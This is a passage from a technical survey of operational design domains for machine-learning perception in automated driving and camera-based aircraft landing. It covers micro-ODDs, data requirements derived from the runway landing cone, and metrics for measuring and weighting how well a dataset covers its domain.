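A score for the detector alone does not show whether the whole system is safe. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from the requirement that an aircraft stay within a narrowing corridor as it lands by camera. Their program learns from simulated images how wrong the position estimate can be at each point of the approach, then computes whether the aircraft could leave the corridor. If it could, the program removes the lighting conditions with the worst errors and repeats the analysis.

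After 12 rounds, the remaining set of lighting conditions had a gap close to normal daylight, where glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. The landing was safe at the same sun angles when the surrounding light was dimmer. All 30 simulated landings inside the set met the requirement, while eight of ten outside it failed. The proof depends on the learned error limits, which held for 92.4% of the samples, and the guarantee assumes that conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples.

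### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

Even an accurate boundary can enclose very different conditions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, proposed dividing an ODD into *micro-ODDs*, each with narrow limits and its own safety claim. In their analysis of following distance, with both cars at 90 km/h, the follower must stay 727 m back if it is on ice and the leader has excellent grip, but 49 m back if both have excellent grip. Under a single ODD that included ice, the follower would have to keep the 727 m gap even on a dry summer day.

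Within each micro-ODD, the safe distance follows from mechanics. The uncertainty is then whether the vehicle has selected the right micro-ODD. If a camera system misclassifies ice as a wet road, the proof for wet roads is still valid but doesn't apply to the road the vehicle is on. Koopman and colleagues therefore consider it useful to divide an ODD only where the vehicle can observe the difference or estimate it well. They also suggest starting with slow, cautious driving in a broad domain and adding less restrictive micro-ODDs as engineers validate them.

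*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) applies the idea to an automated shunting locomotive at Munich North. Its first micro-ODD centers on two tracks of similar complexity in the arrival yard, and the plan is to combine micro-ODDs like this one into a larger domain.

Making a separate perception claim for each micro-ODD keeps good results by day from hiding bad ones at night, but each claim needs its own evidence. Supporting one claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss. To be 95% confident that ten such claims are all true, a developer could require 99.5% confidence in each, which takes about 5,300 pedestrians per micro-ODD and 53,000 in all.

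### When the data cover the domain by construction

If developers draw the ODD around their data, the data will cover the ODD whatever they contain. For example, a hundred recordings of sunny afternoons cover a domain defined as sunny afternoons. The claim "our data cover our ODD" is then true by definition, so it is not evidence of anything. Drawing the boundary around a model's successes creates the same problem, because developers cannot use the tests that defined the boundary to confirm that the model works inside it.

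Held-out records help a little because they can fall outside the boundary, but they come from the same recordings as the anchors. If the test cars never drove in fog, the held-out records contain no fog either. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their validation samples from the same processes as their anchors and did not test a shift between development and operation.

The best reply is that gaps in the data do less harm when the ODD is drawn from the data. If a written ODD permits fog but the data include no fog recordings, the vehicle is allowed to drive in untested conditions. An ODD drawn from the same data excludes fog, so the vehicle must not drive in it. Coverage becomes evidence again once developers compare the boundary with an independently specified domain. The 59% and 46% in the aviation tests are informative because they come from such a comparison. Christensen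 and colleagues accept that without an independent reference, their method cannot establish that an ODD is appropriate.

A boundary drawn from data can cover only the attributes that somebody recorded. If nobody logged the sun angle, the boundary omits it, just as a written ODD does if nobody listed it. Experts no longer set the limits for each attribute, but they still choose which attributes to include.

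The developer must then show how the boundary relates to the target operational domain, using information from sources other than the recordings used to draw it. Suppose the hospital shuttle's developer collected data only from April to September. The developer could use the town's weather station records to work out what share of the timetable falls outside the resulting boundary, and traffic counts to identify the Saturday market.

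The developer also has to show how often each condition inside the boundary occurs, since the overall miss rate depends on these frequencies, as it did for pedestrians by day and at night. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD and sampling test cases according to them.

The kernel boundary contains no such probabilities, because merging near-duplicates removes the effect of how often a condition occurred. The program records the counts separately, but they reflect where and when the developer chose to drive. For the shuttle, the frequencies have to come from the route between the station and the hospital.

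## Turning the domain into requirements on the data

The people who collect images need to know what those images must show, whether experts or recordings set the ODD's boundary. An ODD might cover aircraft up to three nautical miles from the runway. A neural network receives only pixels, so someone has to work out how large the runway looks at that distance, where in the frame it can appear and how clearly it stands out from the grass. Camera-based landing is well documented because its developers have published the domain, the images and the checks.

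### From the landing cone to pixels

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera in its nose. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry is used to calculate the position from the corners. The system has to work inside a "generic landing approach cone", defined by six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude.

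To express these ranges in pixels, a developer must choose a camera. If the focal length is 2,000 pixels, an object of width *W* at distance *d* appears about 2,000 × *W*/*d* pixels wide. A runway 45 m wide is then about 16 pixels wide at the far limit of three nautical miles (5,556 m) and about 607 pixels wide at the near limit of 0.08 nautical miles (148 m). The same geometry converts the angles to pixels.

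| Parameter | Permitted range | Effect in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Runway 607 to 16 pixels wide |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | At the far limit, a runway 3,000 m long is about 30 to 51 pixels tall |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Runway shifts sideways by up to 140 pixels |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction) | −10° to 10° | Runway shifts sideways by up to 353 pixels |
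| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | Runway shifts upwards by up to 281 pixels |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Runway tilts by up to 10° |

Yaw and lateral angle can total as much as 14°, which puts the runway up to 499 pixels to either side of the centre. With the wings level, the pilot's aiming point lies between 203 pixels above the centre and 133 below it. The dataset therefore needs runways throughout a band about 1,000 pixels wide and 340 tall. Cappi and colleagues saw a matching pattern in their own images, with few or no runways near the top and bottom of the frame. In their real footage, runway positions were slightly biased towards the bottom right, apparently because of where people had mounted cameras in the cockpit.

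The conversion also affects how to sample distances. If developers spread their images evenly between 148 m and 5,556 m, half will show a runway less than 32 pixels wide, and only about 6% will show one wider than 200 pixels. Cappi and colleagues noticed that their dataset had few large boxes and warned that this might bias learning close to the runway. Requiring a minimum number of images in each range of pixel widths would prevent this shortage.

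Working through the geometry can also expose mistakes in the ODD. Cappi and colleagues measure distance to the aiming point, which is 300 m beyond the start of the runway. Taken literally, their near limit puts the aircraft 152 m past the start, with two runway corners behind the camera. But another of their conditions requires the whole runway to be visible. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by measuring from the start of the runway and ending the domain 280 m before it.

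### Markings, weather and labels

Geometry determines where the runway appears but not what it looks like. For that, Cappi and colleagues sort the visible features by how much a detector should depend on them:

- *Primary* features define a runway, such as its four-sided shape, its clear edges and its main markings.
- *Secondary* features help but may be absent, such as a control tower or tyre marks.
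- *Tertiary* features should make no difference, such as the colour of the fields or nearby mountains.
- *Quaternary* features indicate some other object, such as the cars and central divider on a motorway.

Each group implies a data requirement. The dataset needs runways with and without tyre marks, runways in many landscapes, and motorways that the detector should ignore. The groups also change with distance. The stripes at the start of a runway are about 1.8 m wide, so with the assumed camera each one is less than a pixel wide beyond 3.6 km. A requirement that the stripes be visible can't apply at the far end of the cone, where a motorway looks much more like a runway.

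Weather conditions have to be translated into image contrast and brightness. Suppose the runway and the grass differ by 60 brightness levels out of 255 up close. At three nautical miles, haze with an optical range of 10 km reduces the difference to about 11 levels, and haze with a range of 5 km reduces it to about two. The landing ODD allows only "clear daylight" without adverse weather, so an engineer can't tell from it whether either case is included.

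That weather limit came from the image generator. Cappi and colleagues used Google Earth Studio, which cannot simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider this critical, so they wrote the restriction into the system's ODD. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and light. Restricting the ODD this way is legitimate if the aircraft stays out of bad weather, but an airline reading the ODD might assume the limit reflects the detector's abilities.

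Labels need a stated precision. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners, whose positions were usually off by a few metres. Different map services and simulators also put the same runway in slightly different places. A sideways error of 3 m on a 45 m runway reduces the overlap between a perfect detection and its label to 0.875. Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the overlap is at least 0.7, so the label error would use up much of the allowed mismatch before the detector made any error. Bougacha and colleagues therefore calibrated the corner positions separately for each image source.

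The label must also specify which runways count. At a large airport, one image may show several runways while the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one. Bougacha and colleagues labelled runways as "In ODD" or, if a parameter was out of range but within twice its limit, as "Extended ODD". They trained one detector on In ODD runways only and another on both groups. The first detector found 4,632 of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways in the test images, and the second found 7,808. But when only In ODD runways counted as correct, the second scored 0.63 on a standard accuracy measure, against 0.70 for the first, because its extra detections counted as false alarms. Developers therefore have to specify in the data requirements whether finding a runway just outside the cone is right, wrong or neither.

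### Checking the images against the domain

Much of this work uses the dataset released in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). It consists mostly of synthetic images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. The generator sets the camera's position, so it can calculate where the runway's corners appear in each synthetic image.

Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in LARD's training images and found that they spanned the whole approach cone. Dario and colleagues, however, found that only 64% of those 12,212 images lie inside the same six ranges. Both results can be true because the positions can cover the whole cone and also extend beyond it, so a lack of gaps in the cone doesn't indicate how many images lie outside it.

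Training on images from outside the cone is not necessarily harmful, and the Extended ODD experiment found that those near the boundary helped. Such images are a bigger problem in a test set, because if a third of the test images lie outside the ODD, the score does not estimate performance inside it.

Some images may accidentally fall outside the domain. Bougacha and colleagues explain that rotations interact, so a generator that applies roll and then pitch also changes the yaw relative to the runway. An image generated close to a limit can therefore end up beyond it.

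The 64% also depends on which version of the limits is used. The 2026 version of LARD narrows the lateral angle to 3° either side but widens most of the other ranges. It allows up to 30° of roll between 4,500 and 6,000 m from the runway, 15° nearer in, and 10° over the last stretch. An image with 20° of roll at 5 km is therefore outside the earlier limits but inside the new ones. Anyone who quotes the share of a dataset inside "the ODD" needs to say which version they used.

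In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes a workflow for checking that a dataset covers the ODD and that every image belongs to it. The developer describes the ODD in ordinary language, splits it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and defines the scenarios that can occur. Software then links each scenario to the images that show it. The developer must collect more images for any scenario that has too few, and can remove images that belong to no scenario. Rabe expects the workflow to shrink datasets without loss of performance, but leaves measuring this on established driving datasets to future work.

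### Splitting by runway

Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same set when they split their data into training and validation sets. They had about 290 images per runway, so if they had shuffled individual images, almost every validation image would have had hundreds of near-copies in the training data. Engineers call it *data leakage* when the training data contains information about the validation images.

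Splitting by runway also shows how much independent evidence there is. The validation set had only five runways. Suppose the detector fails on one runway in five worldwide, perhaps because of an unusual surface. The chance that five randomly chosen runways include none of these is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, however many images each runway contributes. With 79 runways, as in the synthetic test set, the chance of including at least one affected runway is 98% even if the problem affects only 5% of runways.

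Cappi and colleagues describe a trade-off, for a dataset of a given size, between the number of runways and the number of images of each. Thousands of images of the same runway are too alike, but a few dozen may miss the extremes of some parameters. Adding images of new runways helps make the dataset more varied, and choosing camera positions deliberately helps cover the extremes.

Even a split by runway can leak information from the training set into the test set, because parallel runways at an airport share a control tower and a landscape, and often appear in the same image. Bougacha and colleagues therefore split LARD 2.0 by airport, with about half of its 260 airports for training and the rest for testing. The equivalent for road data is to keep each drive within one set, and each street too if the car passes the same place more than once.

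### Ordinary, extreme and mistaken data

Images inside the domain serve different purposes. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and colleagues categorize data by where they lie relative to the ODD and whether they belong there. Their example is an aircraft's permitted range of speed and altitude, but the categories also apply to the landing cone.

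| Category | Meaning | Example for the landing cone |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | 1.5 nautical miles out, close to the centreline, wings almost level |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | The same approach at three nautical miles |
| Feasible corner case | A vertex of the domain, with several parameters at their limits | Three nautical miles out with maximum roll and yaw and every other angle at its limit |
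| Outlier | Outside the domain | Four nautical miles out |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | Taken at 8,000 m but logged as 8,000 feet, or 1.3 nautical miles |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but a missing parameter should have excluded it | Clear sky, but yesterday's snow hides the markings |

Developers need to treat the categories differently. They must deliberately create corner cases, because random sampling hardly ever produces them. Six parameters with two limits each give 64 corners. If the parameters vary independently and evenly, the chance that all six fall in the top or bottom 5% of their ranges is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so a random sample of 12,212 images would probably contain no corner cases.

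Some corners describe situations that cannot or should not occur, such as a steep bank just above the runway. These "infeasible" corners belong outside the domain. The roll limits in LARD 2.0, which tighten as the aircraft approaches the runway, exclude some of them.

Inliers are hard to find because their recorded values look normal, so a check against the ODD would accept the image logged in feet. A developer could catch the error by comparing the recorded distance with the runway's width in the image. A 45 m runway 1.3 nautical miles away should be about 37 pixels wide, but this one is 11. Developers can't run a similar check for a novelty until somebody identifies the missing parameter.

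A shortage of data can also shrink the model's part of the domain. In the flight example, the component that contains the model must handle take-offs at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level upwards. There are too few recordings from below sea level to train on, so Kaakai and colleagues restrict the model to sea level and above. The rest of the component must handle the lower airfields another way.

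### Completeness and representativeness

Standards use two terms to describe how a dataset should match its domain. In the definitions that Cappi and colleagues adopt, a dataset has *completeness* to the extent that it covers the ODD according to specified criteria. It has *representativeness* if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter has the specified distribution. EASA's 2024 concept paper uses both terms in much the same way, but defines representativeness by comparison with the inputs of the intended application. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, also lists both as properties a dataset should have.

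The two aims can require different data. Bougacha and colleagues drew lateral angles evenly between −3° and 3°, so a third of their images lie within 1° of the centreline. If real approaches cluster around the centreline with a standard deviation of 0.5°, about 95% of them lie within 1°. Suppose a detector misses 1% of runways in that central zone and 7% outside it. Its miss rate would be 5% on the evenly spread images and about 1.3% in service. The even set is better for finding weaknesses at the edges, while a set clustered like real approaches is better for estimating overall performance. A developer can use the even set for both purposes by weighting its results, but only if they know how often each angle occurs in service.

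Matching each parameter separately is also a weak test. A driving dataset could have the right shares of night images and rain images without a single image of rain at night, so the requirement has to specify the combinations that matter.

Aviation has no final rules on this. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published a draft third issue of its guidance concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

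The industry standard that should explain how to comply is late as well. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, the two organizations were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but that June EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. Cappi and colleagues based their work on their own interpretation of the unpublished standard, so its final data requirements may differ from theirs.

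### Planning recordings in a city

A simulator can put an aircraft anywhere in the cone, but a test vehicle has to find its roundabouts. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, present a process for urban trucks and trams:

1. List the situations the vehicle must handle and break them down into elements such as road layout, vehicle properties and other road users.
2. Find out which elements existing datasets contain.
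3. Choose places and conditions for new recordings that would fill the gaps.
4. Compare the new recordings with the ODD, and repeat until coverage is adequate.

For step 2, they took the GPS tracks of existing datasets and looked up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. The car dataset nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, included only four roundabouts, and the Bavarian dataset TruckScenes had ten. Within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, the map listed 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings. It also showed a number of junctions where both roads were about 2.5 m wide, slightly narrower than the 2.55 m maximum width for trucks under European law.

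A driver can use these counts to decide where to go, but the Darmstadt roundabouts are only candidates, while those in the two datasets have already been recorded. The map may also be out of date, and a driver who visits a roundabout may not find a cyclist on it. Kroth and colleagues rate road layout as very easy to plan for, weather as moderately easy, and moving objects and temporary roadworks as hard. The process does not specify how many examples of each element are enough.

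### Information missing from the recordings

Developers can check an image against the ODD only if somebody recorded the relevant facts. Weather is often missing. LARD has no weather data, and Kroth and colleagues found that driving datasets give at best a general indication of the weather. They suggest adding data from Open-Meteo, which uses meteorological models to estimate past weather, but these estimates may not match the conditions at the vehicle. To check the robotaxi company's rainfall limit of 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute, developers need a gauge reading from the time of the drive.

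Position can be missing too. LARD's real footage records the time left until landing instead of the distance. Sixty seconds before landing, an aircraft flying at 60 m/s is 3.6 km away and one flying at 80 m/s is 4.8 km away. Developers can therefore only roughly compare the real images with the distance limits, though they can compare the synthetic ones exactly.

Other datasets have labels that are too coarse for the attribute. The tag "rain" does not distinguish 4 mm/h, which the robotaxi's ODD permits, from 12 mm/h, which it excludes. The ODD also includes people on crutches and small children, but a developer who has only the label "pedestrian" cannot count either group in the dataset. Somebody would have to relabel the images in more detail.

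An ODD describes the world outside the vehicle, so the sensor setup often goes unmentioned. Kroth and colleagues count it as part of a dataset's domain, since a camera high on a truck captures the same street from a different angle than one on a car. Focal length matters as much. LARD 2.0 uses images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which corresponds to a focal length of about 887 pixels. At three nautical miles, the 45 m runway is then only seven pixels wide instead of 16, although both cameras satisfy the same landing cone. Software may also shrink the image before the network receives it. Reducing the image width from 2,560 pixels to 640 makes the 16-pixel runway four pixels wide, so the data requirement should specify the runway's size at the network's input.

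## Measuring how much of the domain a dataset covers

When developers know the attribute values of every image, they can measure how much of the ODD their dataset covers. They first divide each continuous attribute into ranges, or *bins*. Rainfall, for example, might be divided into "none", "up to 2.5 mm/h" and "2.5 to 7.6 mm/h". Coverage is the share of these values, or of combinations of them, that appear in the dataset. The same images can score 100% or close to zero, depending on which combinations the developers count.

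### Single values, pairs and cells

*Single-attribute coverage* is the number of an attribute's values that appear in the data, divided by the number that the ODD permits. If the data contain two of the three rainfall bins, coverage of rainfall is 67%. A dataset can have 100% coverage of both rainfall and light but contain no data from rainy nights.

*k-way coverage* is the number of combinations of *k* attribute values that appear in the data, divided by the number possible. With *k* = 2 it is called pairwise coverage, and with *k* equal to the number of attributes it is coverage of whole cells. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, call it projection coverage because each combination includes only *k* of the attributes. In one of their examples, six images vary in three attributes with three values each. The images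 fall into only three of the 27 cells but together include every value of every attribute. Their coverage is 100% for single values, 33% for pairs and 11% for cells.

Cheng and colleagues also let developers require more than one example of a combination. If *N*(*c*) is the number of examples of combination *c* and *w*(*c*) is the number required, then

coverage = Σ min(*N*(*c*), *w*(*c*)) / Σ *w*(*c*).

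Taking the minimum means that images of each combination count only up to the number required, so extra images of sunny motorways cannot make up for missing images of foggy ones.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten attributes of four values each, there are C(10, *k*) × 4ᵏ combinations of *k* values, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attributes out of ten.

| Combinations counted | Number possible | Number in one image | Images needed for 100% |
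|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Pairs | 720 | 45 | Between 16 and 28 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 120 | At least 64 |
| Whole cells | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Full pairwise coverage needs at least 16 images because any two attributes have 16 pairs of values. The argument that 28 are enough starts by numbering each attribute's values from 1 to 4. A standard design from software testing covers all pairs among five such attributes with 16 images.

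1. Use this design for the first five attributes, and give the other five the same values, so that attribute 6 copies attribute 1, attribute 7 copies attribute 2, and so on. The only missing pairs are those in which an attribute and its copy differ.
2. Add 12 images in which the first five attributes all have one value and the other five all have a different one. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the two values, and together they supply the missing pairs.

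These 28 images cover 100% of the pairs, but at most 44% of the triples and less than 0.003% of the cells. The design also assumes that all the combinations can occur and that somebody can find or make an image of each.

The score also doesn't measure performance. The 28 images might include only one or two of heavy rain at night. If the detector misses half the pedestrians in those conditions, it has an even chance of passing a test with a single pedestrian. Two datasets can also both have full pairwise coverage and still differ greatly in value. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes comparing such datasets by how little they repeat the same combinations, or by their coverage at a higher *k*.

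Some metrics combine several levels into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), which assesses simulated driving tests, adds a weighted average of single-attribute scores to a pairwise score. If the two parts have equal weight, a dataset scores 62.5% when it has all the individual values but only a quarter of the pairs. A dataset with quite different gaps could get the same score, so the developer still needs the separate scores and a list of the missing combinations.

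### Choosing the bins

Developers can raise coverage without collecting more data by making the bins wider. Suppose 500 images fall into 500 different cells of the ten-attribute domain, which is less than 0.05% of the total. If the developers merge each attribute's four values into two, only 1,024 cells remain, and the same images could cover up to 49% of them. Narrower bins lower coverage, since halving the width of every bin in all ten attributes multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

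ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage but leaves the bin boundaries to more specific standards or to expert judgment, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025).

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the domain into smaller cells until the model's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell. One example can then stand for the others in its cell. If a detector works at 3 mm/h of rain and fails at 7 mm/h, a bin from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h is too wide, because images at 3 mm/h alone would make it count as covered. Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly apply this rule systematically, because they would need to know the failure rates before testing.

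A developer can approximate it by putting bin boundaries where something is known to change. The robotaxi's speed limit drops at 2.5 mm/h of rain, so a bin should end there. If failures then cluster at one end of a bin, the developer can split it, but should test the new bins on fresh images because the old results determined the new boundary.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) makes bins narrower where an attribute matters more for safety. For the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, it divides the height difference into 30-foot bins, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and the time to closest approach into one-second bins.

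### Removing impossible cells

Some cells describe conditions that cannot occur, such as falling snow at 30 °C. If developers count them, coverage cannot reach 100%. In the example with 27 cells, a rule linking two attributes leaves 21 possible cells, and coverage rises from 11% to 14% with the same images.

Stefani and colleagues used physics to find irrelevant cells in the aircraft example. They counted a height difference of up to 100 feet as a near miss and assumed that the system's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute while the other flies level. With ten seconds left, the height difference can shrink by at most 533 feet, so cells where it exceeds 633 feet cannot lead to a near miss. If both aircraft could climb or descend at that rate, the limit would be 1,167 feet, so the list of irrelevant cells depends on what the developer assumes about the other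 aircraft.

This rule, together with another that removed cells where aircraft were moving apart vertically, reduced the 192,000 cells to 76,416. Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62% because the rules removed most of the cells that the existing data covered. That data came from simulations that nobody had designed for coverage, and its 1.97 million records fell into only 6,455 of the original 192,000 cells.

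Some of the removed cells describe situations that can occur. Aircraft do move apart, and a wrong instruction could turn one back towards the other. The earlier step from 55,296,000 cells to 192,000 was a larger simplification. It ignored the system's previous advice to the pilot, which has nine possible values, and treated the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed because that aircraft flew level in every simulation. A test set could therefore reach 100% coverage without including a case where the other aircraft climbs. A developer who removes cells should record which are physically impossible and which somebody merely judged unimportant.

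Coverage also depends on which attributes the developers list. Suppose a dataset fills all 1,048,576 cells, but the sun is behind the camera in every image. If the developers add the sun's direction as an eleventh attribute with four values, the number of cells rises to 4,194,304 and coverage of the same images falls to 25%. The dataset was already missing the other three directions, but coverage could not measure that gap with the original ten attributes.

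### Counting conditions by how often they occur

The metrics above treat all cells equally, although a rainy weekday evening may be thousands of times as common as hail at dawn. *Occurrence-weighted coverage* adds up the probabilities *p*(*c*) of the cells that have examples. If these cells account for 99% of driving, the score is 99%, however many rare cells are empty.

This avoids spending most of the effort on improbable combinations, but the remaining 1% can matter a lot. Suppose a detector has the following error rates.

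| Conditions | Share of driving | Error rate | Errors per 100,000 cases | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 42% |
| Less common | 9% | 0.5% | 45 | 21% |
| Rare | 1% | 8% | 80 | 37% |
| All | 100% | 0.215% | 215 | 100% |

A test set without the rare conditions has 99% occurrence-weighted coverage, but it misses 37% of the errors and gives an error rate of about 0.14% instead of 0.215%. Adding the rare conditions in proportion to how often they occur helps only a little. A test of 3,000 cases would include about 30 rare ones, and the chance that the detector gets all 30 right is 0.92³⁰, or about 8%. Even if some errors appear, the average of 0.215% does not show that one condition is 80 times as dangerous per case as the most common one.

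Developers therefore need to report results for each cell or group of cells, along with the number of examples in each, because 30 cases without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 9.5%. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway requires its detector to miss at most one person in 100 million. This limit has to apply to each group of people separately. If half the people on the tracks have light skin and the detector almost never misses them, it can roughly meet the limit on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows.

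### Comparing the data with the expected frequencies

A dataset can have examples in every cell but in the wrong proportions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure this mismatch with the *total variation distance*, ½ Σ |*q*(*c*) − *p*(*c*)|, where *q*(*c*) is a cell's share of the test set and *p*(*c*) is its share of the target operational domain. They count only conditions that are also inside the ODD. If the distance is 0.05, the share of any group of conditions differs by at most five percentage points between the test set and the target domain.

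Since nobody knows *p*(*c*) exactly, they report the distance as a range. Suppose 10% of the hospital shuttle's test set is foggy. Before any records are collected, experts' estimates of the share of foggy mornings on the route range from 5% to 30%, and the developer gives each estimate the same weight as ten observations. If four of the first 20 mornings are foggy, the updated estimates range from 15% to 23%, so the distance is between 0.05 and 0.13. After 80 foggy mornings out of 400, the distance is close to 0.10 whichever expert's estimate the developer started with. The calculation assumes independent observations, so if the 20 mornings all came from a single foggy spell, the range would be too narrow.

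A companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated encounters with target distributions, one attribute at a time. It used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the target distribution and *q* is the dataset's. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly where the dataset has almost no data in a range that the target covers. For height difference, the data filled 89.65% of the bins, but the divergence was 1.04, above the study's failure threshold of 0.5. Most of the encounters had height differences within 500 feet, while the target spanned thousands of feet.

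The same data scored "good" on another measure, *Cramér's V*, which squares the difference in each bin and divides by the target share, so sparsely populated bins affect it less than they affect the divergence. Both sets of thresholds are rules of thumb. The targets were also expert assumptions, because the simulations were only meant to demonstrate the method, so a "fail" means the data differ from an assumed distribution, not necessarily from real flights.

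Stefani and colleagues rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA names as one option, because it can fail large datasets for differences that hardly matter. Suppose the target is 50% night images and the dataset has 50.5%. The test statistic is 0.1 for 1,000 images and 100 for a million. The usual limit for rejection is 3.84, so only the larger dataset fails. They also recommend fixing the number of bins in advance and not adjusting it to make a dataset pass.

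### Modelling the domain as a probability distribution

In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a method for attaching probabilities to an ODD. It produces a *probabilistically extended ontology*, a structured list of objects and conditions with a probability for every combination. The worked example is an automatic train.

1. List the objects and conditions that can occur, such as signals, track curves and weather, and divide their properties into classes.
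2. Estimate how often each class occurs.
3. Describe dependencies as functions, for example that fewer pedestrians are about when it rains.
4. Let a program combine these into a Bayesian network, a model from which it can calculate the probability of any cell.
5. Draw cells at random according to their probabilities, and find or create a test case for each.

The first four steps keep the model small enough to be manageable. For ten attributes with four possible values each, a full table would need 1,048,575 separate probabilities. Modeling the frequencies of each attribute separately takes only 30, plus the parameters for the dependencies between attributes.

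With such a model, the overall error rate is Σ *p*(*c*) *e*(*c*), where *e*(*c*) is the error rate in cell *c*. Weighting by *p*(*c*) addresses much of Wiesbrock's objection that combinatorial testing selects cells without regard to their frequency. Developers can test rare cells far more often than those cells occur and then weight the results, as with the evenly spread landing images. They need to test every cell with a non-negligible probability, and the estimate is unreliable if a cell with a large weight has few tests.

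Wiesbrock also uses the distribution to decide when testing can stop. Suppose the highest acceptable miss rate is one in 1,000 and the developer believes the true rate is half that. Limiting the chance of a wrong decision in either direction to 5% takes about 31,500 test cases. The test of 3,000 pedestrians without a miss needs far fewer cases, but a detector that misses one in 2,000 would pass it only about 22% of the time. For a limit of one in 100 million, the same formula gives about three billion cases, so Wiesbrock suggests combining the method with simulation.

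The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. If it rains 10% of the time and 30% of driving is at night, a model that treats the two as independent puts rainy nights at 3% of driving. If the real share is 6%, the model halves their contribution to the error rate. Wiesbrock reports that even rough probability models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments.

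### How many examples a cell needs

Under most definitions, one image fills a cell, but the number a developer needs depends on the claim. To claim a miss rate below 1% in one cell with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300 independent examples without a miss. Doing this for every cell in the ten-attribute domain would take about 315 million. Doing it for every pair of attribute values could take as few as 4,800 images, since each image counts towards 45 pairs. The pairwise claim is weaker because it covers, for example, the average over all rainy nights in the test set, and the miss rate on rainy nights at junctions could still be high.

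Images from one drive also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. If each drive supplies *m* images and the results within a drive have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* images provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With ten drives of 30 images and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. A requirement for a cell should therefore specify a minimum number of images and a minimum number of separate drives, places or people.

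Wrong labels can put an image in the wrong cell. If each of eight attributes is labelled correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, 66% of images have all eight right. In *What to Test Next*, Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label driving scenes and asked four experts to check 100 examples. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 83% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.24.

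The paper is mainly about which empty cells to test first. Combining the values of eight attributes gave 3,840 cells, many without examples. For each empty cell, the program estimates how common it is by multiplying the frequencies of its attribute values, and looks up how often the model failed in similar cells that have examples. It ranks rare cells that resemble known failures highest. Ranking by rarity alone did worse, which makes sense because a rare condition need not be difficult.

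The full method found a wider variety of conditions but was not clearly better at finding failures. With a limit of 500 or 1,000 cells, SliceFinder, an older method adapted to the task, missed less of the failure risk than the full method on all three models tested. The full method did better with a limit of 5,000, but the domain has fewer cells than that.

### Scenario coverage

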